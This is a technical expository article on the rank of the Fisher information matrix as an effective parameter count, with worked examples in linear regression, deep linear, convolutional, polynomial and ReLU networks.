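# The rank of the Fisher information matrix and the effective number of parameters in linear and deep models

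## The Fisher information matrix, its rank and its pseudo-inverse

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. It has one row and one column per parameter. Statisticians use it to work out how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. Machine-learning researchers also use it to measure distances between models and to design training algorithms.

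Textbooks usually assume that the Fisher information matrix is invertible. Neural networks tend to violate this assumption because they often have more parameters than training examples, and many changes to their parameters leave the predictions unchanged. The parameter count is then a poor measure of the model's complexity. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) mentions a degenerate case in which a model's predictions depend only on a sum of parameters. Such a model may have a million parameters, but its Fisher matrix has rank 1. The rank counts the independent directions in which predictions can change, so it seems the natural replacement for the parameter count. Whether it also predicts how well a model performs on new data is a separate and harder question.

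### The score and the Fisher matrix

Suppose a model assigns a probability p(y | x, θ) to each output y, given an input x and a list θ of D parameters. The score is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the parameters, s = ∇ log p(y | x, θ). If the outputs really come from the model, the score averages to zero, because the probabilities sum to one for every θ and their total therefore has no slope. The Fisher matrix is the covariance of the score:

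F(θ) = E[s sᵀ]

Regression makes this concrete. Let the output be a number y = f(x) + ε, where f is the model's prediction and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The log-probability is −(y − f(x))²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so the score is (ε/σ²) ∇f(x). Its outer product with itself is (ε²/σ⁴) ∇f ∇fᵀ. Since ε² averages σ², one sample contributes (1/σ²) E[∇f ∇fᵀ]. Now take M independent samples. Their log-probabilities add, so their scores add, and the cross terms between different samples average to zero because each score does. This gives the form that Seroussi and Zeitouni (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Generalization Error of Nonlinear Learning Models*, work with:

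F(θ) = (M/σ²) E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ]

The factor M scales every eigenvalue equally and does not change the rank. Below, "Fisher matrix" means the matrix for one sample unless M appears.

The rows of the Jacobian J are the gradients for a set of inputs, with one row for each output on each input and one column for each parameter. On M training inputs, the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ is JᵀJ/M, which has the same rank as J, the number of linearly independent rows. More generally, Soen and Sun (2021), in *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning*, write the Fisher matrix for a single input as JᵀCJ, where C is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution with respect to the network's raw outputs. With Gaussian noise, C is the identity matrix divided by σ². For a classifier that uses the softmax function to turn K raw outputs into a vector p of probabilities, C is diag(p) − ppᵀ.

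### Eigenvalues, rank and null directions

If the parameters move a small distance t along a unit vector v, the prediction at x changes by about t ∇f(x)·v, so the mean squared change over inputs is about t²σ² vᵀFv. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives this identity for unit noise and treats it as a measure of a network's robustness.

The matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the predictions respond to a step in that direction, relative to the noise. The rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a null direction. Along a null direction the prediction does not change, to first order, at any of the inputs in the average, because the eigenvalue is a mean of squares and is zero only when every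 term is zero. Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, call the rank the "local dimensionality" of the model. It is local because it can differ from one θ to another.

### A model with two parameters

The smallest useful example is f(x) = a·b·x, a network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinearity. Let E[x²] = 1 and σ = 1. The gradient with respect to (a, b) is (bx, ax), so the Fisher matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), with eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. The network has two parameters, but the rank never exceeds 1 because the output depends only on the product ab.

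At a = 2, b = 1, the rows of the Fisher matrix are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and its eigenvalues are 5 and 0. The eigenvector for 5 points along (1, 2), and the null direction is (2, −1). A step along the null direction to a = 2 + 2t, b = 1 − t changes the product ab from 2 to 2 − 2t². The terms linear in t cancel, so the change is much smaller than the step when t is small. The null direction is tangent to the curve ab = 2, along which the product stays exactly 2. *Dead Directions* (2026) describes the general case, in which the Fisher matrix loses rank along the "singular set", the set of parameters that fit the truth exactly. If the true function is 2x, the singular set in this example is the curve ab = 2.

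Larger product models have the same redundancy. *A Latent-Variable Formulation of the Poisson Canonical Polyadic Tensor Model* (2025) models tables of counts with P indices, where each expected count is a product of P factors or a sum of several such products. Doubling one factor and halving another leaves a product unchanged, so P − 1 parameters per product are redundant. For a single product, the paper proves that the rank is the number of parameters minus P − 1, or the number of cells if that is smaller. A single-product model of a 10 × 10 × 10 table therefore has 30 parameters and a rank of 28. The corresponding formula for sums of products is a conjecture with numerical support. The paper uses the rank as a measure of model complexity.

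A matrix with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse, because inverting it would mean dividing by zero. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, F⁺, keeps the eigenvectors, replaces each nonzero eigenvalue λ by 1/λ and leaves the zeros at zero. At a = 2, b = 1, F⁺ has eigenvalues 1/5 and 0, so it equals F divided by 25, with rows (0.04, 0.08) and (0.08, 0.16). Multiplying F by F⁺ gives a projection instead of the identity, which keeps the part of a parameter change along (1, 2) and removes the part along (2, −1). *Ultimate limit on learning non-Markovian behavior* (2023), which is about inferring the parameters of random processes with memory, argues that a singular Fisher matrix remains useful through inverses of this kind, even though the simple Cramér–Rao bound on the variance of estimates no longer applies.

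The pseudo-inverse is discontinuous where the rank changes. At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero for every x, so F is the zero matrix, with rank 0, and F⁺ is also zero. At a = b = 0.01, the nonzero eigenvalue of F is 0.0002, so the corresponding eigenvalue of F⁺ is 5,000, and it grows without limit as a and b approach zero. A small error in deciding which eigenvalues of F are exactly zero can therefore change F⁺ enormously.

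### Null directions and identifiability

A parameter value is locally identifiable if no other value close to it gives the same distribution of outputs. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, showed that under weak regularity conditions this is equivalent to the information matrix having full rank. Where the rank equals r throughout a neighbourhood, the parameters that give the same predictions form a smooth surface of dimension D − r, and the null directions are tangent to it. Every point on the surface gives the same probability for every possible dataset, so more data cannot help to choose between them. At a = 2, b = 1, the surface is the curve ab = 2.

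*Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) shows that the Fisher matrix of ordinary logistic regression is invertible whenever the input is not constant. It also shows that a small neural network with extra parameters has a singular Fisher matrix over a wide range of parameter values. In these cases, two entries of the gradient are constants, so raising one of the two corresponding parameters and lowering the other in proportion has no first-order effect on any prediction.

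The rank must be constant nearby because it depends only on first derivatives, and at points where it drops below its value nearby, it cannot settle whether the parameters are identifiable. A later note under Rothenberg's title, *Identification in Parametric Models* (2022), illustrates this with the model y = θ² + noise, where the noise has unit variance. The Fisher information is 4θ², which is zero at θ = 0, yet θ = 0 is identifiable because no other value gives a mean of zero. In the model f = a·b·x, the Fisher matrix is also zero at a = b = 0, but the origin is not identifiable because every point on either axis gives f = 0.

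### The sample matrix, the empirical Fisher and the Hessian

The expectation in F runs over inputs and over outputs, and authors differ about which inputs and which outputs they mean. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, sort out the variants. For regression with Gaussian noise they look like this, where rₙ = f(xₙ) − yₙ is the error on training sample n, and ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of the prediction:

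| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population Fisher matrix | whole input distribution | drawn from the model | (1/σ²) E[∇f ∇fᵀ] |
| Sample Fisher matrix | training inputs | drawn from the model | (1/Mσ²) Σ ∇fₙ ∇fₙᵀ |
| Empirical Fisher | training inputs | observed labels | (1/Mσ⁴) Σ rₙ² ∇fₙ ∇fₙᵀ |
| Hessian of the loss | training inputs | observed labels | (1/Mσ²) Σ (∇fₙ ∇fₙᵀ + rₙ ∇²fₙ) |

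The names vary between fields and are easy to confuse. Authors close to statistics often call the sample Fisher matrix the "empirical Fisher", while much of machine learning reserves that name for the matrix with observed labels. Sun and Nielsen call the sample matrix the "observed" one.

At a fixed θ, the sample matrix approaches the population matrix as the number of training inputs grows. For squared-error and cross-entropy loss, the sample matrix equals the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, as *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) sets out. This is the Hessian without the term that contains second derivatives of the prediction. For regression, the sample matrix therefore equals the Hessian if the model is linear in its parameters or fits every training label exactly.

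The empirical Fisher differs from the other matrices. It approaches the Fisher matrix at the best-fitting parameters only when the model can represent the true distribution and there are enough data to find it. A heavily overparameterised network that fits every label has rₙ = 0 for every n, so its empirical Fisher is zero while its sample Fisher matrix equals the Hessian.

The two-parameter model shows how much the matrices can differ. With a = 2, b = 1 and a single training input x = 1, the prediction is 2. The sample Fisher matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) whatever the label. If the label is 2, the empirical Fisher is zero. If the label is 5, the error is −3 and the empirical Fisher is nine times the sample matrix. For that label, the Hessian has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 4). Its determinant is 3, so its rank is 2, while the Fisher matrix has rank 1. The extra rank comes from the t² term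 in the prediction, which the Fisher matrix does not include.

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) argued that the empirical Fisher is considerably less useful than the real matrix as a measure of curvature, and Kunstner and colleagues later added examples. On the Boston housing data, steps based on the empirical Fisher sometimes pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient, which uses the Fisher matrix itself. High classification accuracy does not ensure a good approximation either. In their logistic-regression examples, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation for a correctly specified model with 73% accuracy and a bad one for misspecified models with at least 85%. Saving computation is a weak reason to use the empirical Fisher, because drawing one label per input from the model's own predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the sample Fisher matrix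 with the same amount of computation.

Many textbooks define the Fisher matrix as the expected Hessian of the negative log-probability. Soen and Sun prove that this agrees with the score-based definition when the network's activation function is twice continuously differentiable. The Hessian formula does not hold in general for ReLU networks, because the ReLU function max(0, z) has a kink at zero. The score-based definition needs only first derivatives.

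### How the training set limits the rank

The sample matrix is a sum with one term per training input, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. In regression with K outputs, each term has rank at most K. In classification with K classes, each term has rank at most K − 1, because adding the same constant to all K raw outputs leaves the probabilities unchanged. Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, prove the classification bound for a single input and obtain a bound of N(K − 1) for a dataset of N samples.

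For a network with 1,000,000 parameters and 50,000 training images in 10 classes, the sample rank is at most 50,000 × 9 = 450,000, so at least 550,000 independent directions are null. The empirical Fisher uses one gradient per image, so its rank is at most 50,000. For a network with 100,000 parameters, the limit of 450,000 exceeds the size of the matrix and therefore doesn't restrict the rank.

The limit on the rank is much lower for small batches of data. If a training algorithm estimates the matrix from 128 images and draws one label for each, the estimate has rank at most 128. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) derives this kind of limit and connects it with the finding that methods relying on such estimates were ahead early in training but did not stay competitive with well-tuned first-order methods.

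The population matrix averages over every input that could occur, so its rank can be as high as D, however few training samples there are. For example, in linear regression with three weights, if the three input variables are independent with mean zero and unit variance, and σ = 1, the population matrix is the identity and has rank 3. With two training samples, the sample matrix has rank at most 2. The training data then leave at least one direction in weight space undetermined, but predictions on new inputs still depend on it.

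Sun and Nielsen separate these two sources of lost rank. Intrinsic singularity comes from the structure of the network and affects both the population and sample matrices. For instance, if two hidden units have identical incoming weights, raising one unit's outgoing weight and lowering the other's by the same amount leaves the output unchanged for every input. The null direction of a·b·x is also intrinsic. Observed singularity comes from having finitely many samples and affects only the sample matrix. The distinction matters for test error because moving along an intrinsic null direction changes no prediction to first order, while moving along an observed one may change predictions on every input outside the training set.

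### Counting directions by their size

The rank counts all nonzero eigenvalues equally, whether they are 0.000001 or 1,000,000, which makes it fragile in practice. Grementieri and Fioresi wanted the rank of a closely related matrix, but found it very difficult to determine numerically because tiny perturbations change it, so they tracked the sum of the eigenvalues instead. As a classifier's predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, its Fisher matrix shrinks towards zero, but its exact rank may stay the same. With two classes and one raw output, for example, the factor C is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999.

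Maddox and colleagues take up a smoother count, which they credit to David MacKay's 1992 work on Bayesian neural networks. The effective dimension at scale z, for a positive number z, is

N(z) = Σ λ/(λ + z),

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues λ. An eigenvalue much larger than z adds nearly 1 and an eigenvalue much smaller than z adds nearly 0. Maddox and colleagues apply the formula to the Hessian, but it works equally well for a Fisher matrix. It has a clean meaning in Bayesian linear regression. Suppose that before seeing any data one gives each weight a variance of 1/z, and let λ be an eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for the whole dataset. The data then reduce the variance along that eigenvector from 1/z to 1/(λ + z), and λ/(λ + z) is the fraction removed. The effective dimension adds up these fractions.

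Another common count is the trace, meaning the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the largest eigenvalue. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) identifies it as the usual "effective rank" of the statistical literature. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) points out that it equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero eigenvalues are the same. When they are spread out, the three counts disagree. Here is what each eigenvalue adds to each count, for a matrix with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1, 0.01 and 0:

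| Eigenvalue | Rank | Effective dimension, z = 1 | Trace over largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | about 2.41 | about 1.11 |

If rounding error turns the last eigenvalue into 0.00000001, the rank rises to 5 and the other two counts barely change. The effective dimension never exceeds the rank and approaches it as z shrinks. For these eigenvalues it is about 1.50 at z = 10 and about 3.91 at z = 0.001. More data have the same effect as a smaller z. With 100 independent samples, every eigenvalue is 100 times larger and the effective dimension at z = 1 rises from 2.41 to 3.49, while the rank stays at 4 and the trace ratio at 1.11. An effective dimension is therefore hard to interpret unless both z and the number of samples in the matrix are given.

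The effective dimension also depends on how the model is parameterised, whereas the rank does not change under a smooth, reversible change of parameters. In the two-parameter example at a = 2, b = 1, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 5, so the effective dimension at z = 1 is 5/6, or about 0.83. If we rescale a by writing a = 10c, the model becomes f(x) = 10·c·b·x, and the same function has c = 0.2 and b = 1. The gradient is then (10x, 2x), the nonzero eigenvalue is 104, and the effective dimension is about 0.99. The rank is 1 in both cases, and the predictions are identical. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the Hessian and compare effective dimensions only between models with the same parameterisation.

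## Exact rank in linear regression and deep linear networks

In linear regression, the Fisher matrix does not depend on the weights. If f(x) = w·x, where w is a list of d weights, then ∇f(x) = x and

F = Σ/σ², where Σ = E[x xᵀ].

Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs if they have mean zero, and "input covariance" below means Σ even if they don't. The rank of F is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. For example, if the third input variable always equals the sum of the first two, one direction is missing, and raising the first two weights and lowering the third by the same amount changes no prediction. The sample matrix is XᵀX/(Mσ²), where the data matrix X has one row per training input. It has the same rank as X, which is at most the smaller of M and d.

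With K outputs, the weights form a matrix W with K rows and d columns, and f(x) = Wx. The Fisher matrix contains K copies of Σ/σ² along its diagonal, one per output, so its rank is K times the rank of Σ. A regression from 10 inputs to 6 outputs has 60 weights, and its Fisher matrix has rank 60 if Σ is invertible.

### The rank of a product of matrices

A deep linear network with L weight matrices computes f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x. It can represent only linear functions, but its parameters multiply each other, so its Fisher matrix depends on the weights. Let P be the product of the weight matrices. A small change in the weights changes P by a matrix dP and the prediction at x by dP·x. If Σ is invertible, the mean squared change in the prediction over inputs is zero only when dP = 0. The rank of the Fisher matrix is therefore the dimension of the set of matrices dP that weight changes can produce.

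Take a network with one hidden layer of r units, where r is no larger than d or K, and suppose that W₁ and W₂ both have rank r. By the product rule,

dP = W₂ dW₁ + dW₂ W₁.

The first term can be any matrix whose columns are combinations of the r columns of W₂, which gives rd dimensions. The second can be any matrix whose rows are combinations of the r rows of W₁, which gives rK dimensions. Matrices of the form W₂AW₁, where A is any r × r matrix, belong to both sets, so the sum counts r² dimensions twice. Subtracting them gives

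rank F = r(d + K − r).

This is also the dimension of the set of K × d matrices of rank r, where P has to stay. The formula holds for deeper networks too if r is the narrowest width in the network, including the input and output. Changes to the middle layers add nothing new, because the first or last layer could produce the same dP. With more than two layers, the products of neighbouring weight matrices must also have the largest rank that their widths allow. Random initial weights satisfy this with probability one.

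The following networks all have 10 inputs and 6 outputs:

| Model | Parameters | Rank over all inputs | Rank on 5 training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| One hidden layer of width 4 | 64 | 48 | 28 |
| Two hidden layers of width 4 | 80 | 48 | 28 |
| One hidden layer of width 100 | 1,600 | 60 | 30 |

The network with one hidden layer of width 4 has 10 × 4 + 4 × 6 = 64 parameters, and its Fisher information matrix has rank 4 × (10 + 6 − 4) = 48. The other 16 directions are null because replacing W₁ by GW₁ and W₂ by W₂G⁻¹, for any invertible 4 × 4 matrix G, leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged. Varying each of the 16 entries of G away from the identity matrix gives an independent null direction. In the two-parameter model a·b·x, G is a single number, and varying it moves the parameters along the curve on which ab is constant.

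A second hidden layer of width 4 adds 16 parameters but leaves the rank at 48, because an invertible 4 × 4 matrix and its inverse can now be inserted between layers in two places instead of one. A single hidden layer of width 100 removes the bottleneck, so the product of the weight matrices, P, can be any 6 × 10 matrix. The network then has rank 60, the same as ordinary regression, and 1,540 null directions.

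With 5 linearly independent training inputs, the same formula applies with d replaced by 5, the rank of the data matrix. For width 4, this gives 4 × (5 + 6 − 4) = 28. The predictions on the training set form a 6 × 5 matrix with 30 entries, but a matrix of that shape and rank 4 has only 28 degrees of freedom. Of the 36 null directions on this sample, 16 are intrinsic to the network, and the other 20 disappear once there are 10 linearly independent inputs. The sample rank is then 48, and further inputs do not increase it.

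A network with a single output has a narrowest width of 1, so the formula gives d at every depth. Seroussi and Zeitouni show that in this case the rank of the Fisher matrix equals the rank of the input covariance Σ for any number of layers, including the single layer of ordinary regression. Σ need not have full rank. Their proof writes the Fisher matrix as JJᵀ, up to a constant, where J has one block of rows for each layer. Every block contains the square root of Σ as its last factor, so the rank cannot exceed that of Σ. The first layer's block has that rank unless the product of the later layers' weights is zero. For example, a network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of width 100 and one output has 11,100 parameters, but its Fisher matrix has a rank of at most 10.

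### The two parts of the loss Hessian

Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) proved the general formula for deep linear networks in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, while studying the Hessian of the loss. They split the Hessian into two terms, the outer-product part and the functional part. For squared error, the outer-product part is the Fisher matrix multiplied by σ², and the functional part contains the second derivatives of the predictions, weighted by the errors.

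Let h be the total number of hidden units, and let s be the rank of the matrix E[e xᵀ], where e is the vector of errors on input x. At initialisation, Singh and colleagues find that s is usually the smaller of d and K. The ranks are then:

| Matrix | Rank | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Outer-product part (Fisher matrix) | r(d + K − r) | proved |
| Functional part | 2rh + 2rs − Lr² | proved as an upper bound; equality observed |
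| Whole Hessian | 2rh − Lr² + r(d + K) | observed |

The Hessian can have a much higher rank than the Fisher matrix. For the network with 64 parameters, the last formula gives a Hessian rank of 64, so the Hessian has no null directions at initialisation, while the Fisher matrix has 16 null directions. A network with 10 inputs, 6 outputs and two hidden layers of width 100 has 11,600 parameters, and the formulas give a rank of 2,388 for the Hessian and 60 for the Fisher matrix. The parameter count grows with the products of neighbouring widths, while the Hessian rank grows with the sum of the widths. The Fisher rank stops growing once every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output.

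Training closes the gap between the two matrices. In a linear network, the functional part depends on the labels only through E[e xᵀ], which is zero at the best fit if there is no bottleneck, even when the labels are noisy. The Hessian of the 11,600-parameter network would then have rank 60. Singh and colleagues observed this in a linear network with hidden widths 25, 20 and 15, trained to imitate another linear network. As the errors vanished, the rank of the Hessian fell to that of its outer-product part.

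They checked the formulas by computing full Hessians in 64-bit precision, shrinking the images to 64 inputs to make this feasible. For the image dataset CIFAR10, they used a linear network with hidden widths 50, 20, 20 and 20. The measured ranks matched the formulas exactly at every sample size. With 64 inputs and 10 outputs, such a network has 5,200 parameters, a Hessian rank of 2,440 and a Fisher rank of 640.

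Adding a constant term, or bias, to every unit raises the Fisher rank by at most K. In the network with 64 parameters, the 6 output biases raise the rank by 6. The 4 hidden biases don't raise it further, because the output biases can already produce any constant shift in the predictions. The network then has 74 parameters and rank 54.

The proofs assume linear layers. With the smooth activation function tanh, Singh and colleagues found many tiny but nonzero eigenvalues, so the strict rank was much higher than the formula predicts. The number of non-negligible eigenvalues was still close to the linear prediction. In a ReLU network trained with cross-entropy loss, keeping only as many eigenvectors as the linear formula predicts reproduced the Hessian with little error. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singh and colleagues also proved, under a mild condition on the data, that the rank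 of the Fisher matrix is below the number of parameters by at least one for each active hidden unit. This is because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. With 10 inputs, 4 hidden units and 6 outputs, the bound allows a rank of up to 60, compared with 48 for the linear network.

### Weights of lower rank

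All these formulas hold for typical weights. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) shows that if a model's outputs are polynomials in its parameters, as in deep linear networks, the Jacobian has the same rank at almost every parameter value, and that this rank is the dimension of the set of functions the model can represent. If the Jacobian has full rank at a single point, it therefore has full rank almost everywhere.

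At exceptional weights the rank is lower. For a network with one hidden layer, the earlier count of dimensions works at any weights if the actual ranks of W₁ and W₂ replace r:

rank F = d·rank(W₂) + K·rank(W₁) − rank(W₁)·rank(W₂).

In the example with 64 parameters, the Fisher rank is 46 if W₁ drops to rank 3, 39 if both matrices drop to rank 3, 24 if W₂ is zero and W₁ keeps rank 4, and zero if both matrices are zero. Deeper networks need a separate count for the middle layers. If the middle matrix of the 80-parameter network is zero and the other two have full rank, changes to the first or last matrix have no first-order effect on the predictions. Changes to the middle matrix move the predictions in 16 independent directions, so the rank is 16.

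Arbitrarily small changes to such weights restore the rank to 48, but some eigenvalues are then close to zero, so the pseudo-inverse is very large, as it is near a = b = 0 in the two-parameter model. Singh and colleagues proved that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, keeps the rank of every weight matrix constant for any finite time. The proof assumes square matrices, centred data and starting weights that are balanced between neighbouring layers. In their experiments, the ranks also stayed constant for non-square matrices. The weights may still approach a point of lower rank as training continues, but the rank does not change until they reach it.

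### Convolutions, tensors and polynomials

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to many patches of the input. Singh, Hofmann and Schölkopf (2023), in *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to linear convolutional networks. The width of a layer is now its number of channels times its number of positions. The rank of the outer-product part is at most r(d + K − r), or the number of parameters if that is smaller. For networks with one hidden layer, they derived sharper bounds, which matched the ranks they measured on CIFAR10 as they varied the filter size.

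Their analysis also separates the effect of using small patches from the effect of sharing weights. Suppose that a linear network divides 12 inputs into 4 patches of 3, applies one filter to each patch and produces 2 outputs. If every patch has its own filter, the network has 20 parameters but a rank of at most 16, because each of the 4 filters can be scaled up and its outgoing weights scaled down by the same factor without changing the outputs. If the patches share a filter, there are 11 parameters and only one such rescaling, so the rank is at most 10. Sharing weights lowers the rank but brings the parameter count closer to it.

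The 2023 paper leaves open whether the Hessian rank of Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. Part of their redundancy comes from the attention heads. In a basic head, without biases or position-dependent rotations, the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them therefore leaves the output unchanged, as in a linear network. If the head has dimension 64 and both matrices have full rank, this gives 64² = 4,096 null directions.

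Tensor factorisations generalise the product of two matrices in another way. For tables of counts with sizes N₁, …, N_P and sums of R products, the conjecture in *A Latent-Variable Formulation of the Poisson Canonical Polyadic Tensor Model* is that typical positive parameters give

rank F = min(R(N₁ + ⋯ + N_P) − ℓ, N₁ ⋯ N_P),

where ℓ = R(P − 1) for three or more indices. For two indices, ℓ is the square of the smallest of R, N₁ and N₂. The two-index model is a product of two matrices, so the dimension count for linear networks proves that case when both matrices have full rank. A 10 × 6 table with R = 4 has 64 parameters and rank 48, exactly like the linear network. With three or more indices, the conjecture implies that only the rescalings of individual factors remain redundant. A 10 × 10 × 10 table with R = 4 would have 120 parameters and rank 112.

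In the paper's numerical checks, the formula matched the measured rank for all 100 random parameter draws at each combination of R from 1 to 5, two to four indices, and four table sizes between 10 and 100 per index. For 8 × 8 × 8 tables, the measured rank was 22R up to R = 23 and 512, the number of cells, for larger R, as predicted. The measured ranks count only eigenvalues above about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ times the largest one, so the agreement supports the conjecture but does not prove it.

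Polynomial activation functions remove most of the redundancy of linear layers. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) proves that if every layer before the output has more than one unit and the activation is a generic polynomial (one outside an exceptional set) of high enough degree, the set of functions has as many dimensions as the network has parameters. If the activation is a single power, such as z², scaling a hidden unit's incoming weights can still be offset by rescaling its outgoing weights, which leaves the function unchanged. For the architecture with 10 inputs, 4 hidden units and 6 outputs, typical weights give rank 48 with linear units, 60 with z² and 64 with a generic polynomial of high enough degree. These ranks hold when the input distribution fills a region of space, because a polynomial that is zero on a whole region is zero everywhere. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically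 Identifiable* (2026) extends this line of work to residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input.

### Equal ranks with different eigenvalues

Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann use a quadratic loss θᵀAθ to interpret the rank as an effective number of parameters. If A has rank ρ, a change of coordinates reduces the problem to ρ variables, and the remaining variables have no effect on the loss. The rank describes redundancy well, but it ignores the sizes of the eigenvalues.

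For a linear network with a single output, f(x) = v·Wx, the nonzero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix are the eigenvalues of |v|²I + WᵀW if Σ is the identity matrix I and σ = 1. With 10 inputs, 4 hidden units, a vector v of length 1, and all four singular values of W equal to 1, the Fisher matrix has four nonzero eigenvalues equal to 2 and six equal to 1. Dividing v by 100 and multiplying W by 100 leaves the predictions unchanged and the rank at 10, but the four larger eigenvalues rise to about 10,000 and the other six fall to 0.0001. The effective dimension at z = 1 drops from about 5.7 to about 4.0.

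The rank also does not depend on the labels or on the noise variance, which only rescales the eigenvalues. In a regression with 10 weights and 5 linearly independent training inputs, the sample rank is 5 whether the labels are accurate or random. Gradient descent on the squared error never moves the weights along the 5 null directions, so their components in those directions keep their initial values. Two runs from different starting points can therefore both fit the training data exactly and still disagree on new inputs.

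## Rank and eigenvalues in nonlinear networks

A deep linear network with one output and d inputs has a Fisher matrix of rank at most d, however many weights it has. A nonlinear activation function removes nearly all of this redundancy. Take a network with one hidden layer of N units:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(qᵢ), where qᵢ = wᵢ·x/√d.

Here wᵢ contains the d incoming weights of hidden unit i, vᵢ is its outgoing weight and φ is the activation function. The derivative of f with respect to the weight from input j to unit i is vᵢ φ′(qᵢ) xⱼ/√(Nd). In a linear network φ′ = 1, so this derivative is a multiple of xⱼ for every hidden unit, and only d of the Nd derivatives are linearly independent functions of x. If φ is nonlinear, φ′(qᵢ) depends on the input differently for each unit, so all Nd derivatives can be linearly independent.

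### Nearly full rank with smooth activation functions

Seroussi and Zeitouni turn this observation into a theorem. They assume that the inputs and weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, that φ is five times differentiable, that φ and its derivatives are bounded, and that φ′ is not constant. As N and d grow in proportion, the expected rank of the population Fisher matrix divided by Nd tends to 1. The network has Nd + N weights, so the expected rank is close to the maximum when d is large. For d = N = 50, the theorem suggests a rank of about 2,500 out of 2,550, compared with 50 for the same network without the nonlinearity. Seroussi and Zeitouni remark that the same argument works for deeper networks.

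The proof uses only the block of the Fisher matrix that belongs to the first-layer weights, because the whole matrix has at least the rank of any such block. With a function like tanh, the block is a sum of three parts:

- A diagonal part, whose entry for a weight into unit i is proportional to vᵢ² times the variance of φ′(qᵢ) over inputs. In a linear network this variance is zero.
- A part of rank at most N + d + 2, which includes everything that a linear network would have.
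- An error, which splits into another part of comparatively low rank and a part whose largest eigenvalue tends to zero.

The diagonal part has rank Nd. Adding a matrix of rank r can lower the rank by at most r, and N + d is much smaller than Nd when N and d are both large. The remaining error can cancel only diagonal entries that are about as small as the error itself. These entries belong to the small fraction of units whose outgoing weight vᵢ is close to zero.

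The assumption that φ is bounded excludes polynomials, for which the theorem can fail. With φ(z) = z², the output is a quadratic form in x with only d(d + 1)/2 coefficients. For d = 50, the rank therefore cannot exceed 1,275, about half the rank the theorem gives for bounded functions.

For tanh, older identifiability results give the exact rank. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) recall in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* that the function a tanh network computes determines its parameters, apart from reordering hidden units and flipping signs. A null direction at typical weights would imply a continuous curve of weights with the same predictions. Reordering and sign flips only jump between separate parameter values, so no such curve exists and the rank at typical weights is the full 2,550.

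### ReLU networks and functional dimension

Seroussi and Zeitouni mistakenly list ReLU among the activation functions that satisfy their smoothness assumption; ReLU has a kink at zero and is unbounded. Unlike tanh networks, ReLU networks have at least one null direction per hidden unit, because of the rescaling described earlier. For d = N = 50 without biases, this limits the rank to 2,550 − 50 = 2,500.

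Grigsby and colleagues developed a theory of the rank for ReLU networks of any depth. They define the batch functional dimension as the rank of the Jacobian on a given finite set of inputs, and the full functional dimension as the largest such rank over all finite sets of inputs at which the derivatives exist. In regression, the batch functional dimension is the rank of the sample Fisher matrix, and the full functional dimension equals the rank of the population Fisher matrix if the inputs have a positive probability density everywhere.

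Let the layer widths be n₀, n₁, …, n_L, from input to output. Grigsby and colleagues proved that the functional dimension is at most

n₀n₁ + n₁n₂ + ⋯ + n_{L−1}n_L + n_L,

which is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. They also proved that some weights reach this bound if every layer is narrower than the one before it.

Other weights give a functional dimension below the maximum, and they are not always rare. The rank is the same at almost every parameter setting of a deep linear network, but in a ReLU network it can differ between whole regions of parameter space. Grigsby and colleagues give an example with one input, two hidden units and one output, with a ReLU applied to the output as well. The network has 7 parameters. In one region of parameter space, its function has two bends, two slopes that can vary separately and an adjustable height, so the functional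 dimension is 5, the maximum. In another region, the final ReLU makes the output zero everywhere except along one rising line. The function then depends only on where the line starts and how steep it is, so the dimension is 2.

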